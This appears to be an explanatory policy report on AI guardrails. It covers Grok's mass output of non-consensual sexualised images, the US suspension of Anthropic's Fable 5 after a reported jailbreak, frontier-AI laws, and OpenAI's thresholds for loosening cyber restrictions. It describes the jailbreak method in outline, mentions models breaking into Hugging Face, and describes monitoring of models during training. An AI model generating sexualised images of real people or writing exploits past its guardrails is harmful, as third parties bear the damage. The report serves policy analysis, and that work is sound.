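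On December 31, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The fourteenfold increase followed Musk's post, so publicity seems to have mattered as well as weak guardrails.

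The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| All images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Method | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and reporters checked a selection | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 |
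| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women and children |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million, including some 23,000 of children |

The estimates differ mainly because the two organisations counted different things. CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear, and the Times chose a conservative figure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample. Sampling error barely affects CCDH's total, because a share of 65% in a sample that large is accurate to within about one percentage point. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, and sampling error alone could put it between about 19,000 and 28,000.

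The best estimates are therefore at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and, under the broader definition, about 3 million of people overall. The number of victims is harder to know because the Times used models to identify women and sexual content, which doesn't show whether a woman was real or had agreed to the picture.

X first responded on January 8 by limiting image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X stopped everyone from asking Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules didn't cover Grok's own app or website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app was still undressing real people in images.

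Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the images broke the law. Indonesia and Malaysia also announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Governments and X had started to act within weeks, but they could not recall pictures that people had already seen or saved.

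### The argument from adult autonomy

Many people who want fewer guardrails believe adults should be free to decide for themselves what to read, write and ask. Someone who writes an erotic story with ChatGPT in private bears any risk themselves, and they usually know better than OpenAI whether it is worth taking. A refusal also applies to everyone who asks, including those who would come to no harm. OpenAI accepts much of this argument and lists treating "adults like adults" as one benefit of estimating users' ages.

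The argument is weaker against a company than against a government. OpenAI doesn't stop anyone from reading erotica by declining to write it, and an adult who dislikes the rule can use Grok, which has a "Spicy" mode. But if a handful of companies supply nearly all the chatbots people use, a refusal they share looks more like a general ban.

User autonomy does not justify the Grok images, because it covers only the risks people take with their own lives. Users chose to make these pictures, but the harm fell on the women in them, who had no say. One woman wrote under a sexualised image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission."

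The argument covers only adults, so it depends on telling them apart from children. The chance that a child might get through doesn't by itself justify denying adults access, just as shops sell alcohol although some teenagers get hold of it. The decision should depend on how many minors an adult mode would reach and how badly it would affect them. OpenAI shelved its plan for such a mode without publishing an answer to either question.

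Users in crisis are the hardest case, since they may be adults and the harm falls on them. Someone who is suicidal can want something tonight that they would reject next week, and a person can become attached to a chatbot without ever deciding to accept the risk. This is a good reason for ChatGPT to behave differently when a user shows signs of crisis, but a much weaker reason to keep erotica from everyone else, unless OpenAI can't reliably recognise a crisis. The missing alerts in the teenage version suggest that it could not yet do so reliably.

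### What carries over to hacking and biology

The victims of a hack or an epidemic are third parties, like the women in the Grok images. A user who wants an exploit cannot accept the risk on behalf of the company it will be used against, so adult autonomy is a very weak argument for giving everyone these abilities. An engineer attacking their own system is an exception, because they are taking the risk themselves. But a classifier cannot check whether the system is theirs, just as Grok could not check whether the woman in a photograph had agreed.

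Grok also suggests that guardrails can matter even when the same tool exists elsewhere. Software for faking nude pictures had been around for years. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for it, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but Grok's was far larger. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, attributes the difference to Grok's reach, ease of use and place inside a large platform. Similarly, many people who would never download and retrain an open model might try writing exploits with ChatGPT if it let them.

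The rate of misuse seen with images shouldn't carry over to hacking or biological weapons. Making a picture took one sentence and no skill, whereas a hacker needs a target and some use for the access, and someone planning an epidemic needs a laboratory. A far smaller share of users would therefore do harm, though each of them could do much more of it. Restricting access to paying users, as X did, would probably also work less well, because a fee that deters bored users won't deter a criminal who expects to make money.

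Age is also easier to check than honesty, because it appears on a document. A security customer can pass every identity check and still attack someone. But vetting for hacking or biology involves far fewer people than age estimation does, so the company can look at each of them more closely.

The harm from Grok was unusually easy to see because Grok posted the images in public, and outsiders had counted them by January 22. Even so, X took eight days after Musk's post to impose its first limit. Hackers hide what they do, so a company that had opened up its model's hacking abilities might take much longer to notice its mistake. An attacker working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace on the Zero Energy test network could complete about a dozen break-ins in eight days, one after another.

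## What have governments ordered or required?

Governments have mostly let AI companies choose their own guardrails. The clearest exception came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department responded to a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 by barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic shut it down for everyone, three days after releasing it. Anthropic added a stricter classifier before restoring access.

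### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the night of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials its researchers had got past Fable's guardrails. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at about 5:20 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

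The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide.

Commerce cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the concern was the jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a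 report by the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos, which may have been another reason for the order. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

Barring foreigners is an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, which vetted users already had without the cyber guardrails. The order makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign intelligence services, or if export law was the quickest tool they had.

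### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

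Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but outside experts reached a similar conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions a normal defender would. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. The Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

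Stamos also organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, asking the government to reverse the order. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), he warned that the order set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. He was partly right about the effect on defenders, because the classifier that Anthropic built in response flags more harmless coding requests, though it also blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

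David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way around the guardrails separating Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks also argued that Anthropic could not credibly call a bypass minor, because it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

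A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company told Fox that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, just a demand to take Fable down.

Anthropic had told the public that guardrails made Fable safe to release, so the administration had good reason to treat a reported bypass as urgent before anyone knew how much it unlocked. The administration's case that the bypass was serious is much weaker. Fox reported that it opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos, but Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's reading of the report both contradict that. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the guardrails from before and after the order and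 agreed that both were extremely strong.

The two sides also had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score fairly high on ease of use, since Anthropic describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

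### How the models came back

The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos first. On June 26, Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In the letter granting the exemption, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

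Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane called the result a ceasefire in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

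As reported, these terms do not specify which requests Fable must block. The government negotiated a tighter guardrail with one company but did not write a rule on how tight other companies' guardrails should be. Anthropic separately promised to give officials access to future models and their guardrails for testing before release.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors to China. It had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

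The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation meant to keep products away from military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits the order badly, because the order also covered people with no connection to those services, such as a Canadian accountant using Fable.

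A more basic difficulty is that Fable's users never receive the model. They send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but the weights stay on the servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access and would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

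Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory with access could copy the model by distillation, which is a little like receiving the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. People can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, with difficulty, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished programs.

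An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. If the court doesn't rule, the next company to receive such a letter could face the same uncertainty. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need formal approval from the other departments that review export licences, so a few officials can send one quickly.

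Members of Congress questioned the approach. Their June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as a significant new use of export controls. At the July hearing, Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

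### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

On the day Commerce partly restored Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers instead of the public. The government had approved each of the roughly 20 customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI objected to making this a habit because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users.

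Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, and the approved customers got it with guardrails on. OpenAI warned them that the guardrails would block some legitimate work. The government was therefore restricting who could use the model even with guardrails, whereas trusted access normally determines who can use a model with fewer guardrails.

CAISI tested Sol further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted."

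The official was formally right, since OpenAI had agreed to a request. But Commerce had forced a competitor's model offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. Kessler later made the threat fairly plain when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in the federal courts in late June.

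Despite Trump's order, the government did not break with Anthropic completely. On June 26, Commerce allowed federal agencies and other organisations to use Mythos, and Bove reports that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts.

The timing led some people to suspect that the export order was punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied this and said the administration valued Anthropic's technology. Amazon's report did give officials a separate reason to act, but they acted through a secret letter, so outsiders had little evidence with which to judge the denial.

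The Pentagon dispute was mainly about what a customer may use Claude for. Companies usually set such limits in contracts and usage policies, which work differently from guardrails. If an analyst asked Claude to match names with addresses, nothing in the request would show whether the list was for a surveillance programme or a charity's newsletter. A contract can still forbid the surveillance, but the company has to detect a breach, which is hard when the customer's work is secret. If it does, it can usually only cancel the service or sue.

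A guardrail doesn't depend on the customer's honesty, but it can only respond to what reaches the model or classifier. Removing either a guardrail or a contractual limit leaves the other in place. If Anthropic had agreed to every contract clause the Pentagon wanted, Claude could still have refused some requests because of its training.

OpenAI contractually limits Daybreak Red customers to testing systems they are authorised to test. If OpenAI dropped this limit at a government's demand, the public version of ChatGPT would be no more likely to write exploits.

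### The executive order on voluntary review

Ten days before the export order, Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It creates a voluntary process for "covered frontier models." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

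The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models. A developer that stayed out of the process could release a model without guardrails and not breach the order. The order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that puts the legal risk on the user.

The order is also much narrower than the companies' own guardrails. Its test measures hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking might never qualify for review.

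Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House planned to share it only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported it was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials would object if a company lifted a particular guardrail, or what evidence they would accept.

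Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models. The government can therefore review models whose guardrails the developer can still tighten after release, but not models that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. Excluding open models makes more sense in the case of Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to volunteer for review, than in the case of American companies that publish weights.

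### What state and European law require

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. In Europe, the AI Act is binding, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply. A useful test of these rules is what would happen if OpenAI switched off its hacking classifiers for every user.

| Rule | Main requirements | Would it forbid the change? |
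|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | None, since review is voluntary | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Only while OpenAI's own framework promised the classifiers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Probably the same as in California |
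| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Probably the same, with an outside check |
| EU code of practice, published in 2025 | Release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable | Yes, if the change made the risks unacceptable |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds they use, and to follow it. If OpenAI committed in its framework to using classifiers for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, switching them off would break the law. But OpenAI could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

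California's law therefore makes it hard to remove a guardrail secretly, but not openly. It also protects whistleblowers, who may be the first to notice when a company's actions differ from what it publishes. The law covers only very large harms, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. A guardrail against erotica would fall outside it, and one against small-scale fraud might too.

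SB 53's fines are small for the companies it mainly covers. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine would cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity would probably deter OpenAI more than a fine would.

New York's legislature came closer to a prohibition in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that made the law much more like California's. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

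Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes its law as the first in any state to do so. An auditor could catch a company that had quietly weakened a classifier while still committing to the original in its framework. The company would probably have much less to fear from the audit if it had rewritten the framework first.

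Congress could override some of these state rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily block certain state laws. If the bill blocked the frontier-model laws without replacing them, American companies would be legally freer to drop the guardrails they have promised.

The European code comes closest to forbidding the change. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to release a model, or keep it on the market, only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Those risks include help with large cyberattacks and biological weapons. The code lists possible mitigations, including trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and access limits that admit only vetted users. OpenAI would have to show that the risk stayed acceptable without its classifiers, perhaps because other defences had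 improved.

The code still leaves a great deal to companies' judgement, because they write their own criteria for what is acceptable. But under the AI Act, even a company that doesn't sign the code must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue and, in serious cases, restrict or recall a model. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

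### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing that frontier developers be required to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not support a general pause.

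Most of these proposals cover training and testing, so they wouldn't by themselves stop a company from switching off the guardrails on a model it had already released. The power over deployments that Anthropic supported in June could prevent that if the law treated such a change as a new deployment. Otherwise, a company could pass every test with its classifiers on and remove them a month later.

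Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by burdening their smaller competitors. Anthropic could benefit because a company worth close to $1 trillion can afford auditors and resident evaluators much more easily than a new one can. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only above a revenue or ability threshold, as California does.

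The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up. Anthropic does have a selfish reason to want written rules, since a secret letter took its best model offline for 18 days. But rules for every frontier developer would also protect its competitors from such letters.

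## By what test do companies decide that a restriction can be lifted?

Most of the new laws on frontier models hold a company to its own published safety framework. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI's central promise is to release a dangerous model only once guardrails "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient, and the framework covers adding guardrails in far more detail than removing them.

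### OpenAI's two thresholds for hacking

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A ransomware attack that closed one hospital for a week would be far too small to count. OpenAI handles smaller harms through its other safety measures.

A model reaches the High threshold for hacking if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at a larger scale. It could do this by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws.

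A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity level for many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Guardrails don't affect which threshold a model reaches, so Astra would still be a Critical model even if it refused every hacking request. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, because attackers may find a way past the refusals. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since someone may later get the same model to do more.

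OpenAI also doesn't wait for proof. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1, two days before it released the model.

### What counts as enough protection

Under the framework, OpenAI can defend a release with any mix of three arguments. The first is that users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. The second is that monitoring will catch people who do get it before they cause too much harm. The third is that the people with access will not misuse it.

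Trusted access replaces one of these arguments with another. OpenAI's case for standard Astra relies heavily on the model refusing to write most exploits, but with reduced refusals the case has to rely much more on OpenAI having chosen the right customers.

The argument that users are trustworthy has the least evidence. OpenAI suggests checking that a model resists misuse through expert attacks, public jailbreak bounties and counts of jailbreaks found in earlier releases. For checking that users are trustworthy, it suggests only widening access in stages and watching carefully for abuse. This can work for small crimes, but it is a poor way to learn about rare, very large ones.

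The framework also gives no number for "sufficiently minimize." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment." This seems mostly right. Two careful committees could disagree about whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks was enough without either breaking the rules.

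Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because nobody knows how to convert a jailbreak rate into an expected number of deaths. But OpenAI's process already includes setting a pass mark for each safeguard it relies on. Publishing those marks before the tests would let outsiders see whether the company had lowered one to fit a result.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU code. Its top tier for hacking uses nearly the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but it counts much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A $5 billion cyberattack would therefore count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall well short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. Whether OpenAI "followed its framework" when it loosened a guardrail can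 depend on which framework is meant.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI staff write two reports on a model that may cross a threshold, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or narrower access. OpenAI acknowledges that Anthropic had a similar pair of reports first.

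The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports. The board itself can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require it to approve a release in advance.

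OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who produce the reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that each subject now has its own lead. That could easily improve the individual reports, but it leaves the Safety Advisory Group with more responsibility for noticing a risk that falls between two subjects.

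### What the August rewrite has changed

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the document, which mostly dates to 2023.

The announcement was late by the framework's own standard. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking abilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

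After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On September 1 it said that safeguards for a Critical model must keep malicious users from getting such attacks and quickly contain a model that acts without authorisation.

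Whether this satisfied the halt rule depends on whether those requirements count as the missing Critical standard. They are serious, and they caused OpenAI delays. But a standard that a company writes for a particular model just before releasing it constrains the company much less than one it wrote well in advance.

So far, OpenAI has mostly changed how it trains and tests models. For models at Sol's level or above, detectors now check internal activity at every token during training and evaluation runs that use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

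In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing a frontier training run. The company was still working on a framework to codify the idea. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have replaced its 2025 Preparedness Framework, so its test for giving a user fewer guardrails is still whether it thinks the risk is small enough.

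### Rules for loosening

The Preparedness Framework has one explicit rule for lowering requirements in response to events outside OpenAI. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable guardrails, OpenAI may relax its own in that field. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its guardrails would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is.

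The reasoning is sensible, because refusing to help prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). The clause would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but if a competitor weakened its guardrails every few months, OpenAI could do the same each time and remain slightly stricter. These small changes could add up. The same could happen if developers compared each new open model only with existing ones.

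OpenAI could now make a plausible case for using the clause on older models. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly caught up with Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, so GPT-5.6 Sol's help with exploits probably gives a criminal little advantage. The argument would fail for Astra, which is still ahead of Kimi.

Daybreak doesn't need this clause, since OpenAI justifies it by who the users are. Giving everyone the same abilities by switching off Astra's hacking classifiers would almost certainly require a new assessment, because the framework requires one when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes the earlier reports out of date. The same people would then apply the same test as for a new model.

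OpenAI expects some of these restrictions to be temporary. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, describes a brief "defender's window" before offensive abilities become widely available. The proposals include no test for when that window has closed.

Anthropic has also made its policy depend more on what competitors do. In February 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe." Any leading company can make this argument at any time, so although it may well be true, it gives outsiders very little idea of when Anthropic would stop.

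Anthropic has loosened its guardrails more often than OpenAI has, most clearly with its biology blocks on Fable 5. Starting too strict and then loosening the limits is reasonable, because an early mistake mostly wastes users' time. But outsiders can't judge whether a particular change was safe unless the company publishes how many harmful requests the looser classifier misses, which Anthropic did not do for biology.

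Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses "Critical Capability Levels" as its triggers and applies some mitigations before a model reaches one (Google DeepMind, 2025). Early-warning tests feed into a broader assessment, which ends in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Google makes that decision itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some fields.

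Companies decide for themselves whether to lift a restriction, though outsiders can contribute evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has tested both OpenAI's and Anthropic's guardrails, but it cannot block a launch, and neither company needs its agreement to loosen a guardrail later.

### How a user qualifies for fewer guardrails

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and verify their identity. OpenAI checks a government-issued document and compares its photograph with a selfie. It rejects scans and digital copies. According to OpenAI, the person also needs an eligible ChatGPT plan, the Advanced Account Security setting, and hardware security keys. A hardware key is a small device the user must have with them to log in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough.

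Chong (2026), in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, announced the key requirement in July on behalf of Yubico, which sells such keys. Yubico benefits from the requirement, but it is a good one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1 million people apply, including 100 attackers, and vetting approves 500,000 honest applicants and only two attackers. If thieves take over one in 5,000 approved accounts each year, about 100 criminals would still get access within a year, and almost all the benefit of careful vetting would be lost.

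Besides the applicant's identity, OpenAI considers the risks, what the applicant wants to do, and how well they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Approved users must agree to a policy against cyber abuse, which includes using otherwise legitimate techniques maliciously, without permission, or beyond the permission they have. The agreement won't stop a criminal, but it removes the excuse that the rules were unclear and gives OpenAI simple grounds for a ban.

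One of Anthropic's conditions, the default 30-day retention of Fable and Mythos traffic, applies even to users who never ask for fewer guardrails. That can be a problem for a security firm that has promised its clients not to leave their code on anyone else's servers.

### Does vetting favour large firms?

OpenAI has spoken against "picking winners and losers," but any vetting system favours some applicants over others. The charge that OpenAI's system favours large organisations is strongest for Daybreak Red, because individuals cannot apply for it. An independent researcher therefore has no way to apply for fewer guardrails on GPT-6.2 Astra, however good their record.

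Organisations aren't guaranteed access either. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* invites them to apply for Blue but only to "inquire" about Red. A large customer with a contact at OpenAI will presumably find that easier than a firm of five people, but OpenAI states that neither a contract nor a purchase secures access.

Organisations may also have an easier identity check, because OpenAI may verify a business as a whole instead of checking each employee individually. This is convenient, but it isn't clearly safer. OpenAI would know the name and face of an approved freelancer, and might know much less about one of 3,000 people at an approved bank. The bank does have managers, logs and a reputation to protect, but these advantages are a reason to ask freelancers for other evidence rather than to exclude them.

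Individuals also seem to have less recourse than companies when something goes wrong, since a company's security team could at least ask its account manager. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes passing verification, receiving a welcome email for Daybreak Blue and losing access a day later without an explanation. Another user reports the same problem. Two complaints don't show how common this is, and OpenAI may have had a reason it could not share.

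OpenAI's best answer to the charge is funding for defenders. On September 3, the day it released Astra, it announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. Its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites interest from critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and maintainers of open-source software, groups that include many of the defenders least able to afford a frontier model.

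The subsidy makes access cheaper but doesn't make approval easier. According to the credits form, expressing interest doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model. A volunteer who maintains a popular code library might therefore get free use of Sol with reduced refusals but have no way to apply for the same thing on GPT-6.2 Astra. The criticism is fair for Red but much weaker for Blue, which individuals can get.

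OpenAI has acknowledged that restricting Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A fairer version of Red would accept individuals who could show a record of finding flaws and reporting them responsibly. Such a record is hard to fake, and it is more relevant than the size of someone's employer to whether they will misuse an exploit.

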